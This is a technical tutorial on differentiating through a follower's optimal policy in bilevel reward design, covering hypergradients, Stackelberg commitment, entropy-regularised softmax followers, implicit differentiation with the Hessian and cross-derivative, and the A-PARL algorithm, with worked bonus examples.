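# Differentiating through a follower's optimal policy in reward design

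## A leader sets the rewards, a follower optimises them

Reward design is the task of choosing a reward function for an agent that will learn to maximise it. The party that chooses the reward usually wants something other than the reward. For example, an employer who offers a bonus for careful work wants profit, while the worker wants the bonus. Researchers model such pairs as a leader, who sets the rewards, and a follower, who optimises its behaviour for them, and they judge the leader by what the follower ends up doing.

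When the reward function has many adjustable parameters, trying every setting is impractical. The usual approach is gradient ascent, which adjusts all the parameters at once in the direction that improves the result fastest. To find that direction, the leader must know how the follower's optimal behaviour would change if the reward changed slightly. That behaviour is itself the result of an optimisation, so the leader has to differentiate through it.

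### The follower's problem

The follower acts in a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential decisions. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

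For example, a technician might look after a machine for an employer. The state is the machine's condition each morning, and the actions are a careful service and a quick one. The transition probabilities give the chance that the machine will run well tomorrow after each kind of service. The reward is the day's pay, including any bonus, minus the effort. A reward t days ahead counts γ^t times as much as one today.

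A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Following it produces a trajectory, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The value function is the discounted reward that a policy collects on average from a given state:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

The Q-function is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V^π(s′)]. The advantage, A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average in that state.

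The running example in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a corridor of three cells, illustrates these quantities. A step left or right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best plan from the middle cell is to keep stepping right, so the value there satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.9 · V, which gives 0.976. The left-hand cell has a value of 0.857. Stepping left from the middle and acting optimally afterwards has a Q-value of 0.792. Its advantage is therefore −0.183, consistent with the general rule that no action has a positive advantage under an optimal policy.

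### The leader's problem and its gradient

Let x be the reward parameters, the numbers the leader controls, and r_x the reward function they produce. Write J(x, π) for the follower's expected value from the starting states when the reward is r_x and the policy is π. The policy that maximises it is the follower's best response, π*(x). The leader has an objective of its own, f(x, π), such as the machine's output minus the bonuses paid. The leader's problem is then:

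maximise F(x) = f(x, π*(x)) over x, where π*(x) = argmax_π J(x, π)

This is a bilevel problem because the solution of one optimisation problem appears inside another. The formula requires the best response to be unique. Several recent papers ensure this by adding a bonus for randomness (entropy) to the follower's objective.

In practice a policy is a set of numbers too, such as the weights of a network. Call these policy parameters θ, and the optimal ones θ*(x). The leader's total derivative, known as the hypergradient, follows from the chain rule:

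dF/dx = ∂f/∂x + (dθ*/dx)ᵀ ∂f/∂θ, evaluated at θ = θ*(x)

The first part, the direct term, is the effect of x on the leader's objective with the follower's policy held fixed. The second part, the response term, is the effect x has by changing that policy. It contains the response Jacobian dθ*/dx, a matrix with one row for each policy parameter and one column for each reward parameter.

Standard policy-gradient methods already estimate one factor of the response term, the effect of the policy on the designer's return. The other factor, the effect of the reward on the policy, is considerably harder to compute because a whole planning or learning procedure lies between the reward and the policy. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) separated the two factors in the same way. Implicit differentiation obtains the harder factor from second derivatives of J, and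 a simpler closed form exists for followers with an entropy bonus.

A simplified version of the technician's case shows why the response term matters. Let θ be the share of services done carefully and x the bonus rate for them. Careful work gets more tiring as the technician does more of it, so the technician maximises xθ − 5θ², and the best response is θ*(x) = x/10. Careful work is worth 8θ to the employer, who earns f = (8 − x)θ after paying the bonus. At x = 2, the technician does a fifth of the services carefully. The direct term is −0.2, because a higher bonus costs more for the same work, and an employer who followed this term alone would cut the bonus to zero. The response term is (8 − 2) · 0.1 = 0.6, because a higher bonus also brings more careful work. The hypergradient is the sum of the two terms, 0.4, so the employer should raise the bonus. The best rate is 4.

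The response term can be nonzero only if the employer and the technician have different objectives. If they had the same objective, ∂f/∂θ would be zero at the technician's optimum, so the response term would be zero however strongly the technician reacted to the bonus.

Papers on the subject share this decomposition but use different names and symbols. *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues, 2024) calls the two parts the direct and indirect influence of x. *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Kudo, Tanabe and colleagues, 2026) calls them the direct and indirect effect, and *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) refers to the second part as the influence term. The symbol θ is the most likely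 to cause confusion, because several papers use it for the leader's parameters.

| Quantity | Symbol | Symbols in other works |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's parameters | x | θ in Kudo and colleagues, Kusaka and colleagues and Sorg and colleagues; ψ in Garrido-Merchán |
| Follower's policy | π | g in Kudo and colleagues and Kusaka and colleagues; μ in Sorg and colleagues |
| Follower's policy parameters | θ | φ in Garrido-Merchán |
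| Best response | π*(x) or θ*(x) | g with a dagger in Kudo and colleagues and Kusaka and colleagues |
| Leader's objective | f, or F with the best response put in | J_L in Kudo and colleagues and Kusaka and colleagues; u₁ in Garrido-Merchán |
| Follower's objective | J | J_F in Kudo and colleagues; u₂ in Garrido-Merchán |
| Temperature (weight on the entropy bonus) | λ | β in Kudo and colleagues and Kusaka and colleagues; τ, playing the part of 1/λ, in Sorg and colleagues |

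The papers also differ in substance, though the chain rule is the same in each. Thoma and colleagues have the leader minimise a loss, which flips the signs, and they average over a random context ξ that can represent the weather or a population of followers with different tastes. In Kusaka and colleagues' paper, the leader changes the transition probabilities, while the follower's reward function is fixed and unknown to the leader.

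### What moving first means

Games with this order of moves are called Stackelberg games, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The leader fixes x, the follower observes the resulting reward and optimises until it can do no better, and then the leader receives f. The leader must commit to not revising x once the follower has adapted, and the follower must trust that commitment. Keeping it takes some discipline in the employer example, because the direct term is −0.4 at the best bonus rate. Once the technician has settled into careful work, the employer would gain by quietly lowering the bonus slightly.

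Although the leader changes x at every step of gradient ascent, the commitment model still applies if the follower treats each reward as final. Zhang and Parkes (2008) make this assumption explicit in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*. Their agent is "myopically rational", meaning that it plans for the current incentives and does not reason about later ones. A technician who worked badly this month to get a larger bonus next month would violate this assumption, and θ*(x) would no longer describe the technician's behaviour.

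If the employer and technician chose at the same time, each taking the other's choice as given, the employer would have no reason to pay a bonus and the technician no reason to work carefully, so both would earn nothing. Committing to a bonus of 4 earns the employer 1.6. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which the leader commits to a coin flip. The leader's first action earns it 2 if the follower plays its first action and 4 if the follower plays its second. The leader's second action earns it 1 or 3 in the same cases, so its first action is better whatever the follower does. The follower wants to match the leader. In simultaneous play, the leader takes its first action, the follower matches it, and the leader earns 2. If the leader instead commits to playing each action with probability one half, the follower is indifferent between its two actions, and if it then picks its second, the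 leader earns 3.5 on average.

That gain depends on how the follower breaks the tie. If the leader puts slightly more weight on the first action, the follower switches and the leader's payoff drops to about 1.5. The usual convention, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. This makes the optimum well defined, but a real follower may not break ties that way.

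The same contrast appears between learning algorithms. In Garrido-Merchán's calculation, two players each control one number. The first earns the product of the two numbers, and the second earns minus the product. When both start at 0.5 and follow their own gradients with a step size of 0.1, they spiral away from the equilibrium at zero, and their distance from it grows from 0.707 to 0.907 after fifty steps. If the first player instead differentiates through the second player's next step, the distance shrinks to 0.502. Letting the follower learn faster than the leader does not fully replace the response term. Kudo and colleagues report that a leader who uses only the first-order gradient can miss the best policy even when the follower has time to stay optimal, particularly where the two objectives conflict.

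Ordinary reward tuning respects the order of moves, since the designer picks a reward, trains the agent, looks at the score and then tries another reward. But it doesn't give the designer the derivative of the score with respect to the reward parameters. To estimate the slope in each of a thousand parameters by nudging them one at a time, the designer would have to train a thousand more agents, while the hypergradient gives all the slopes from one trained follower. The hypergradient requires more knowledge of the follower, however. In Thoma and colleagues' experiments, the gradient method needs one follower response per step plus first-order information about the follower's MDP, while the gradient-free baseline needs two responses but only the leader's score.

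### Where the problem came from

In 1934, von Stackelberg described a market with two firms, a leader that commits to an output and a follower that then chooses its own. When his book appeared in English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2010), the economist Eric Maskin noted that the model anticipated subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires every player's plan to be optimal from each point of the game onwards. Bracken and McGill began the study of the nested structure in its own right within mathematical optimisation with *Mathematical Programs with Optimization Problems in the Constraints* (1973). They mainly looked for properties that make the whole problem convex and therefore tractable.

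Zhang and Parkes applied the idea to MDPs and called it policy teaching. An interested party adds a non-negative incentive to the agent's reward in each state, subject to a limit on the expected total incentive, to make the agent's new optimal policy as valuable as possible to the interested party. A linear program can find incentives that teach a given policy, but finding the best teachable policy is NP-hard. Zhang and Parkes proved this by building an MDP in which the agent takes or leaves a series of items. Taking an item reduces the agent's reward by the item's weight, and the incentive must make up for that loss, so choosing which items to incentivise within the limit is a knapsack problem. They solved the general problem with a mixed integer program that has a binary variable for every state and action, and it handled problems of about 20 states and 5 actions. The method uses no gradients,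 which would have been of little use with all-or-nothing choices like these.

A year later, *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) arrived at the same nesting by asking which reward function evolution should give an animal to maximise its fitness. The paper simulated an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for every time step the agent was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. An exhaustive search over 3,240 reward functions found that the best ones penalised thirst, although the fitness function ignored it. If the penalty was too large, the agent drank enough but ate too little. Penalising thirst helped because the agent had only one lifetime to learn where to go and in what order. A leader's best reward can therefore differ from the leader's own objective, even when the follower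 has no prior interests.

Exhaustive search is feasible over four numbers but not over four hundred, so Sorg and colleagues used gradients instead. Their agent looks a limited number of steps ahead, computes Q-values for the reward it has been given, and picks actions at random, favouring those with high values. Drawing on earlier work by Neu and Szepesvári, they showed that the derivative of those Q-values with respect to the reward parameters obeys a recursion much like the planning recursion, so an agent can compute both together. Gradient steps on the designer's return then improve the reward during the agent's life. The Q-values have kinks wherever two plans tie for best, and the convergence proof assumes that learning never reaches a point where the policy has no derivative.

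## Why the follower's response must be smooth

In the technician example, the best response θ*(x) = x/10 rose steadily with the bonus because each careful service was more tiring than the last. A finite MDP has no such gradually increasing penalty built in. Its follower takes the best action, so a slightly larger reward usually leaves its behaviour unchanged and occasionally makes it switch to a different action.

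Suppose the follower faces an all-or-nothing choice between working and resting. Working takes c units of effort and earns a bonus x, so its reward is x − c, while the reward for resting is 0. The work is worth b to the leader, who earns b − x if the follower works and nothing if it rests. With b = 3 and c = 1, the follower rests when x is below 1 and works when x is above 1. The leader's payoff is therefore 0 when x is below 1 and 3 − x when x is above 1.

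The derivative of this payoff is never positive and does not help the leader find a good bonus. At x = 0.5 the slope is zero, so a leader who starts there does not move, even though raising the bonus to 1.1 would lift the payoff from 0 to 1.9. At x = 2 the slope is −1, which is the direct term alone, so a leader who starts there keeps cutting the bonus until a step crosses 1 and the payoff drops from nearly 2 to 0.

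### Constant between ties

The same thing happens in any finite MDP without regularisation. Suppose that for some x each state has one action that is strictly better than the others. Q-values change continuously with the reward, so the same policy remains optimal after a small enough change in x. The best response is then constant around x, and its derivative is zero. The policy can jump to another only where two actions tie. An MDP with 20 states and 5 actions has about 95 trillion deterministic policies, so the leader's payoff may have many jumps, but the response term is still zero between them.

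The follower's optimal value varies more smoothly with x than its policy does. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2012, first published in 2007) proved that if the reward has bounded derivatives in x, the optimal Q-values change at a bounded rate and are differentiable at almost every x. In the bonus example, the follower's value is the larger of 0 and x − 1, which has a kink at x = 1 but no jump. The leader's payoff does jump there, because it depends on the follower's action rather than the follower's value.

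### Breaking the tie

At x = 1 the follower is indifferent, and the leader's payoff could be anything from 0 to 2. An optimistic leader relies on the strong Stackelberg convention that ties go the leader's way, and a pessimistic leader assumes the worst. If Π*(x) is the set of optimal policies, the two problems are:

optimistic: maximise over x the largest f(x, π) with π in Π*(x)

pessimistic: maximise over x the smallest f(x, π) with π in Π*(x)

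In the optimistic problem, the leader's best choice here is a bonus of exactly 1, which gives a payoff of 2. The pessimistic problem has no solution, because the leader earns 1.99 with a bonus of 1.01 and 1.999 with a bonus of 1.001, but nothing with a bonus of 1, where the follower rests. Kudo and colleagues start from the optimistic version, in which the leader maximises over both x and the follower's choice among its best responses. Both conventions specify what the follower does at the tie, but its response still jumps there.

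### A bonus for randomness

The usual remedy is to change the follower's objective. The entropy of a policy in state s measures how random its choice is:

H(π; s) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

It is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. An entropy-regularised follower receives r_x(s, a) + λH(π; s) at each step, where the temperature λ is a positive number. Its optimal policy is the softmax, or Boltzmann, policy:

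π*(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ)

Here Q is the optimal soft Q-function, which counts future entropy bonuses as well as rewards. It satisfies Q(s, a) = r_x(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], with V(s) = λ log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ). V is a smoothed maximum that approaches the largest Q-value as λ shrinks.

The policy is unique because entropy is strictly concave, so only one mixture of actions is best in each state. Every action keeps some probability because entropy increases at an infinite rate as an action's probability rises from zero. The policy is differentiable in x because the equations for Q and V contain only smooth functions. *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* (Yang, Gao and Yuan, 2024) shows that discounting makes these equations a contraction. They therefore have exactly one solution, which varies smoothly with the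 reward.

Some methods smooth only the choice of action. Neu and Szepesvári apply a softmax to the ordinary optimal Q-values, which still have kinks. Their follower plans as if it will act optimally later, then chooses its action with some randomness. An entropy-regularised follower accounts for its own future randomness when it plans, which removes the kinks. The two policies are the same when there is only one decision, as in the bonus example.

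A common variant penalizes the follower for departing from a reference policy, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The softmax then multiplies each action's exponential by that action's probability under the reference policy. The entropy bonus is the special case where the reference policy is uniform over actions.

### The bonus example with a temperature

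If the follower works with probability p, it maximises p(x − c) + λH(p). Setting the derivative in p to zero gives x − c = λ log(p/(1 − p)), and therefore:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − c)/λ))

The probability of working now rises smoothly with the bonus at the rate dp/dx = p(1 − p)/λ, which implicit differentiation with second derivatives confirms. Over many time steps, changes in the value of later states enter as well. The leader earns F(x) = p(b − x), so the hypergradient is:

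dF/dx = −p + (b − x) p(1 − p)/λ

At x = 1 and λ = 0.5, the follower works half the time. The direct term is −0.5, the response term is 2 · 0.25/0.5 = 1.0, and the total is +0.5. As in the technician example, a leader who ignored the response would get the sign wrong and cut the bonus.

The payoff is highest where the two terms cancel. Writing u for (x − 1)/λ, this happens when eᵘ + u = 2/λ − 1, and the payoff there is λeᵘ. For λ = 0.5 the best bonus is about 1.40 and earns 1.10. The 0.40 above the cost of effort buys reliability, since it raises the chance of work from 50% to 69%. At lower temperatures the follower needs less of a premium:

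| Temperature λ | Best bonus | Chance of work at the best bonus | Leader's best payoff | Slope at x = 0.5 | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 69% | 1.10 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 94% | 1.62 | 0.16 | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 1.05 | 99.5% | 1.94 | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 49.5 |
| tends to 0 | tends to 1 | tends to 100% | tends to 2 | tends to 0 | grows without limit |

### Fidelity against a usable gradient

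A low temperature λ brings the model closer to a follower who always takes the best action, but it makes the gradient nearly zero at most bonuses and very large near the cost of effort. The probability that the follower works rises from 12% to 88% as the bonus goes from 2λ below the cost of effort to 2λ above it. At λ = 0.01, that range is 0.98 to 1.02. At a bonus of x = 0.5, the gradient is so small that a leader using a step size of 0.1 would need about 1.3 billion billion steps to raise the bonus by the first 0.01. At x = 1, the gradient is so large that one step of the same size setting would raise the bonus to 5.95, where the leader loses 2.95.

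A high temperature gives moderate slopes over a wide range, but they are the slopes of a different problem. If a leader chooses 1.40 because it assumes a temperature of 0.5, but the follower always takes the better action, the leader earns 1.60 when it could have earned almost 2.

One compromise is to start with a high temperature and lower it while the leader learns. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) do this in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, treating entropy as "only an intermediate tool". They tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid where the leader places a goal and the follower walks to it. The leader's objective favoured a goal near the centre but also a follower that tended to move down and right. Fixed temperatures, whether high or low, gave worse final results than a falling one.

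But cooling has to be slow. In the schedule for which Zeng and colleagues prove convergence, the temperature is inversely proportional to the twentieth root of the number of steps, so it only halves over the first million. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound on the squared gradient is inversely proportional to the tenth root of the number of steps with cooling, and to the cube root at a fixed temperature. Halving the bound therefore requires multiplying the number of steps by about a thousand with cooling, but only by eight at a fixed temperature.

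Other methods keep the regularisation. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) uses a fixed KL penalty to give the follower's problem curvature near its solution. Many convergence proofs assume that the follower's gradient is large whenever its policy is far from optimal. Gaur and colleagues show that this assumption can fail even for smooth policies that give every action some probability.

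### What happens as the temperature goes to zero

For a fixed reward, the regularised policy quickly approaches an optimal one as λ shrinks. An older bound shows that the follower's loss of reward is at most proportional to λ. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, proved that in finite problems the loss falls much faster, roughly as exp(−Δ/λ), where Δ is the smallest gap in advantage between an optimal action and a suboptimal one. They also proved that no better exponent is possible. Their proof treats 1/λ as time. As this time passes, the probability of each action grows or shrinks at a relative rate equal to its advantage, as in an idealised, continuous-time version of natural policy gradient, a standard learning algorithm.

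In the bonus example, Δ is the distance of x from 1. At x = 1.5, lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the chance of resting from 0.7% to 0.005%. But at x = 1.01 and λ = 0.1, the follower still rests 47.5% of the time, and λ would have to fall to 0.002 to cut this to 0.7%. The fast rate therefore helps little when the leader is choosing x, because the best bonus moves towards the tie as λ falls. At the best bonus, the chance of resting is λ/(3 − x), which shrinks only about in proportion to λ.

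If several policies are optimal in a finite problem, Müller and Cayci show, as do Zeng and colleagues, that the limit is the one with the most entropy, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it. This policy may favor some optimal actions over others. Suppose two actions earn the same reward, but the first leads to a state with two equally good options and the second to a state with only one. With γ = 0.9, the follower takes the first action 65% of the time at every positive temperature, and so also in the limit, because it values the randomness of its later choices.

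Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, obtain an even split by computing the Q-values at one temperature, choosing actions at a higher one, and letting the ratio of the lower to the higher go to zero. They also point out that with continuous states or actions the ordinary limit may not exist. An error in the Q-values that shrinks in proportion to λ can still affect the policy, because the softmax divides it by λ. The limit can also miss the best action. If a follower chooses a number between 0 and 1 and only exactly one half earns a reward, a policy that starts from uniform randomness has zero probability of choosing one half at any temperature.

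The leader needs a result about its own objective. Thoma and colleagues cite earlier proofs that both the follower's and the leader's problems approach their unregularised versions as λ goes to zero. In the bonus example, the leader's best payoff over all bonuses tends to the optimistic value of 2, because the best bonus approaches 1 from above. The payoff at the tie itself, x = 1, does not tend to either the optimistic value or the pessimistic value of 0. The follower works half the time there at every temperature, so the leader's payoff is always 1.

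Zeng and colleagues prove that the follower's policy and the leader's gradient each differ from their zero-temperature versions by at most a constant times λ. Their proof assumes that the follower's Hessian is invertible at every temperature, including zero. The bonus example violates this assumption, because at x = 1 and λ = 0 the follower's reward is the same whatever it does, so all its second derivatives are zero. The bound on the policy also fails, since at x = 1 + λ the follower works 73% of the time however small λ is, while at zero temperature it would always work. Guarantees of this kind therefore cover only problems without such ties, and not the jumps that made smoothing necessary.

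### Followers that really are random

The right temperature depends on why the entropy bonus is there. Sometimes the bonus describes how the follower behaves, since people are not perfectly consistent and engineers often train artificial agents with an entropy bonus. Kudo and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, often uses entropy to model an expert whose choices vary. In these cases, the temperature is a property of the follower that the leader has to estimate, and letting it go to zero would make the model worse.

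In other work the entropy bonus is a mathematical convenience. Kudo and colleagues say their main technical reason for it is to guarantee that a unique optimal policy exists. *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2022), which studies very large populations of agents, replaces a greedy policy with a Boltzmann one because the greedy policy has no usable derivative. A leader who uses the bonus for convenience should check the final reward against a follower that optimises without it.

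The leader also earns less if it mistakes a random follower for a nearly deterministic one. Suppose the follower's true temperature is 0.5, but the leader assumes 0.01 and offers a bonus of 1.05. The leader expects the follower to work 99.5% of the time, for a payoff of 1.94. The follower actually works 53% of the time, and the leader earns 1.02. A bonus of 1.40 would have earned it 1.10.

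## Implicit differentiation with the Hessian and the cross-derivative

In the bonus example, the follower's chance of working had a formula, so its derivative was easy to find. Most followers come from a long training run, and their best response θ*(x) has no formula. But once a follower is fully trained, the gradient of its objective with respect to θ is zero, and implicit differentiation uses this condition to find the derivative of θ*(x).

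### Deriving the formula

Let the follower have d policy parameters and the leader n reward parameters. Subscripts stand for derivatives, so J_θ is the follower's gradient in θ. At an optimum no small change in the policy raises J, so:

J_θ(x, θ*(x)) = 0

This is a system of d equations, one for each policy parameter. It holds for every x, because the follower optimises again after each change in the reward. The left side therefore stays at zero as x moves, and its total derivative in x is zero as well. The reward parameters affect it directly, through the reward, and indirectly, through θ*(x). The chain rule gives one term for each route:

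J_θx + J_θθ · dθ*/dx = 0

If the matrix J_θθ has an inverse, the response Jacobian follows:

dθ*/dx = −J_θθ⁻¹ J_θx

The cross-derivative J_θx has d rows and n columns. Its entry in row i and column j measures how fast the slope of the follower's objective J in policy parameter i changes as reward parameter j increases, with the policy held fixed. The Hessian J_θθ has d rows and d columns and measures how fast the slopes change as the policy changes. If J is sharply curved, a small policy change brings the slopes back to zero, so the follower responds little. The product of the inverse Hessian and the cross-derivative has d rows and n columns, the same shape as the response Jacobian.

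For the technician who maximises xθ − 5θ², the Hessian is −10 and the cross-derivative is 1, so the response is 1/10, as before. With several policy parameters, the Hessian also captures how they interact. Suppose the technician has two jobs with separate bonuses, and effort on either job makes the other more tiring:

J = x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ − 5θ₁² − 5θ₂² − 6θ₁θ₂

Each bonus directly changes the marginal payoff of effort only on its own job, so the cross-derivative is the identity matrix. The Hessian has −10 on its diagonal and −6 elsewhere. Solving the two equations shows that a one-unit increase in the first job's bonus raises effort on that job by 0.156 and lowers effort on the second by 0.094, a drop that an employer would miss by looking only at the cross-derivative.

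Putting the response Jacobian into the leader's chain rule gives the full hypergradient:

dF/dx = ∂f/∂x − J_θxᵀ J_θθ⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ

Every term on the right refers to the trained policy. The leader needs no record of the training that produced it.

Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, used this formula to build a learning rule for games in which both players choose continuous variables. The leader updates its variables using its total derivative, and the follower uses its ordinary gradient. The leader's step size must shrink relative to the follower's, so that the follower has effectively converged before each leader update. Fiez and colleagues proved that in zero-sum games, the only stable resting points of this process are local Stackelberg equilibria. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial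 Training* (2022) applied the rule to reinforcement learning, with one policy as the leader and an adversary's policy as the follower. The same formula applies in reward design, where the leader's variables are the parameters of the follower's reward.

### When the derivative exists

The derivation assumed that θ*(x) is differentiable. The implicit function theorem gives conditions under which it is. Suppose that at (x₀, θ₀) the follower's gradient is zero and the Hessian is invertible, and that the gradient has continuous first derivatives near that point. Then, for x close to x₀, exactly one function θ(x) near θ₀ keeps the gradient at zero. This function is continuously differentiable, and its derivative is −J_θθ⁻¹ J_θx.

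The theorem concerns points with zero gradient, which include minima and saddle points. If all the eigenvalues of the Hessian are negative, J curves downwards in every direction, so the point is a local maximum and remains one for small changes in x. But a follower may have two very different good policies, and a change in the reward can make the second better than the first. A follower that always finds the best policy then switches to the second, while the solution given by the theorem still follows the first and doesn't show the switch.

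One way to rule this out is to assume that the follower's problem has a single peak. *Distributed Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking for Networked Multi-Leader Multi-Follower Games* (2024) does this by assuming that every follower's cost curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, so the Hessian always has an inverse. Each follower's cost in that model depends only on its own action and the leaders' actions, so the joint Hessian splits into one block per follower, and each block can be inverted separately.

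The follower's best response can be differentiable even where the Hessian is singular. If J = −(θ − x)⁴, the best response is θ* = x, which has a slope of 1. But the Hessian and the cross-derivative are both zero at the optimum, so the implicit differentiation formula gives 0/0.

### The bonus example in log-odds

The follower in the bonus example works with probability p. Let its policy parameter θ be the log-odds of working, log(p/(1 − p)), also known as the logit. Unlike p, it can take any real value, so gradient steps never produce an impossible probability. The follower's gradient is:

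J_θ = p(1 − p)(x − c − λθ)

It is zero at θ* = (x − c)/λ, which agrees with the softmax policy found earlier. Differentiating J_θ once more, in θ and in x, gives at the optimum:

J_θθ = −λp(1 − p)

J_θx = p(1 − p)

dθ*/dx = p(1 − p) / (λp(1 − p)) = 1/λ

The probability changes with the logit at the rate p(1 − p), so dp/dx = p(1 − p)/λ, which matches the slope from direct differentiation.

The cross-derivative and the Hessian can both be tiny even when their ratio is not. With x = 2, c = 1 and λ = 0.1, the follower rests about once in 22,000 decisions. The cross-derivative is 0.000045 and the Hessian is −0.0000045, so the response, which is the negative of their ratio, is 10. Adding an error of 0.00001 to the Hessian would change the computed response to −8.3.

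The small numbers come from the choice of coordinates. If p itself is the policy parameter, the Hessian is −λ/(p(1 − p)), about −2,200 in this case, and the cross-derivative is 1, but the predicted change in behaviour is the same. The leader can therefore infer little about the follower's response from the size of the Hessian without knowing how the parameters determine the policy.

### Estimating the two matrices

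In a larger problem, the leader cannot write J down, but it can estimate both matrices from the follower's trajectories. Let S_t be the sum of ∇_θ log π(a | s) over the actions taken from the start up to time t. This vector, the score, points in the direction that makes those actions more likely. The standard policy-gradient formula multiplies each reward by the score of the actions that could have led to it:

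J_θ = E[ Σ_t γ^t r_x(s_t, a_t) S_t ]

With the policy held fixed, x affects only the reward. The cross-derivative therefore has the same form, with the gradient of the reward in place of the reward:

J_θx = E[ Σ_t γ^t S_t (∇_x r_x(s_t, a_t))ᵀ ]

Column j of the cross-derivative is the follower's policy gradient with ∂r_x/∂x_j as the reward function, so estimating it requires no second derivatives.

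The Hessian needs more care, because θ affects J_θ in two ways. It determines the scores, and it also determines how often each trajectory occurs. Let P be the probability of a trajectory up to time t. Its gradient is P · S_t, and the product rule gives its second derivative:

∇²_θ P = P (S_t S_tᵀ + ∇_θ S_t)

The outer product S_t S_tᵀ is a matrix that contains the product of every pair of entries in the score. The other part, ∇_θ S_t, is the sum of the second derivatives of log π. Weighting by the rewards and adding up gives the Hessian:

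J_θθ = E[ Σ_t γ^t r_x(s_t, a_t) (S_t S_tᵀ + ∇_θ S_t) ]

*Stochastic Dimension-reduced Second-order Methods for Policy Optimization* (2023) gives the Hessian in this form. *Momentum-Based Policy Gradient with Second-Order Information* (2022) uses an equivalent version, which it credits to Shen and colleagues (2019). The outer product can make the estimate noisy because the score of a long trajectory is a sum of many terms. *A Variance-Reduced Cubic-Regularized Newton for Policy Optimization* (2025) derives another expression, whose estimates have a bound that does not grow with trajectory length.

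Even an unbiased estimate of the Hessian gives a biased estimate of the response, because the formula divides by the Hessian. Suppose the true Hessian is −0.125 and the cross-derivative is 0.25, so the response is 2. If the estimated Hessian is −0.05 half the time and −0.2 the other half, it is right on average. But the estimated responses are 5 and 1.25, which average about 3.1 rather than 2.

### The A-PARL algorithm

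Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, applied the formula to reward design in MDPs. Their leader scores each whole trajectory τ with a utility U_x(τ) and maximises the average score, plus a term Z(x) that depends only on the reward parameters. In their main application, the utility measures how well the reward function predicts human preferences between trajectories. Their algorithm, A-PARL, repeats four steps:

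1. Hold the reward fixed and improve the follower's policy by K steps of policy-gradient ascent, each based on N sampled trajectories. Call the result θ_K.
2. Estimate the Hessian and the cross-derivative at θ_K, and form −J_θθ⁻¹ J_θx.
3. Sample trajectories from the policy at θ_K and estimate the leader's gradient. The direct term is the average of ∇_x U_x(τ) plus the gradient of Z. The response term is the average of U_x(τ) times the score of the whole trajectory, multiplied by the transposed response Jacobian.
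4. Take one gradient step in the reward parameters, then return to the first step.

The response term arises because the follower generates the leader's data. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that earlier preference-learning methods ignored this, since they fitted a reward function to the collected trajectories as if its parameters did not affect which trajectories the follower produced.

A-PARL uses θ_K in place of θ*(x), and the formula can be badly wrong if K is too small. In the bonus example with x = 2, c = 1 and λ = 0.5, the optimal logit is 2 and its true derivative with respect to x is also 2. If training stops at a logit of −1, the Hessian is positive and the formula gives −5.2, which wrongly implies that a higher bonus would discourage work. Stopping at a logit of 1 gives 1.4. The convergence proof addresses this error by increasing K by one with each reward update, so the follower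 takes 100 policy steps before the hundredth update.

The proof also assumes exact values for the gradient, the Hessian and the cross-derivative. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that only sampled estimates are available in practice and leave that case to standard techniques. The theory therefore does not cover the bias from inverting a noisy Hessian.

### A missing term in the printed Hessian

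The Hessian formula in *PARL* contains ∇_θ S_t but not the outer product S_t S_tᵀ. Differentiating the scores while treating the trajectory distribution as fixed would produce this omission.

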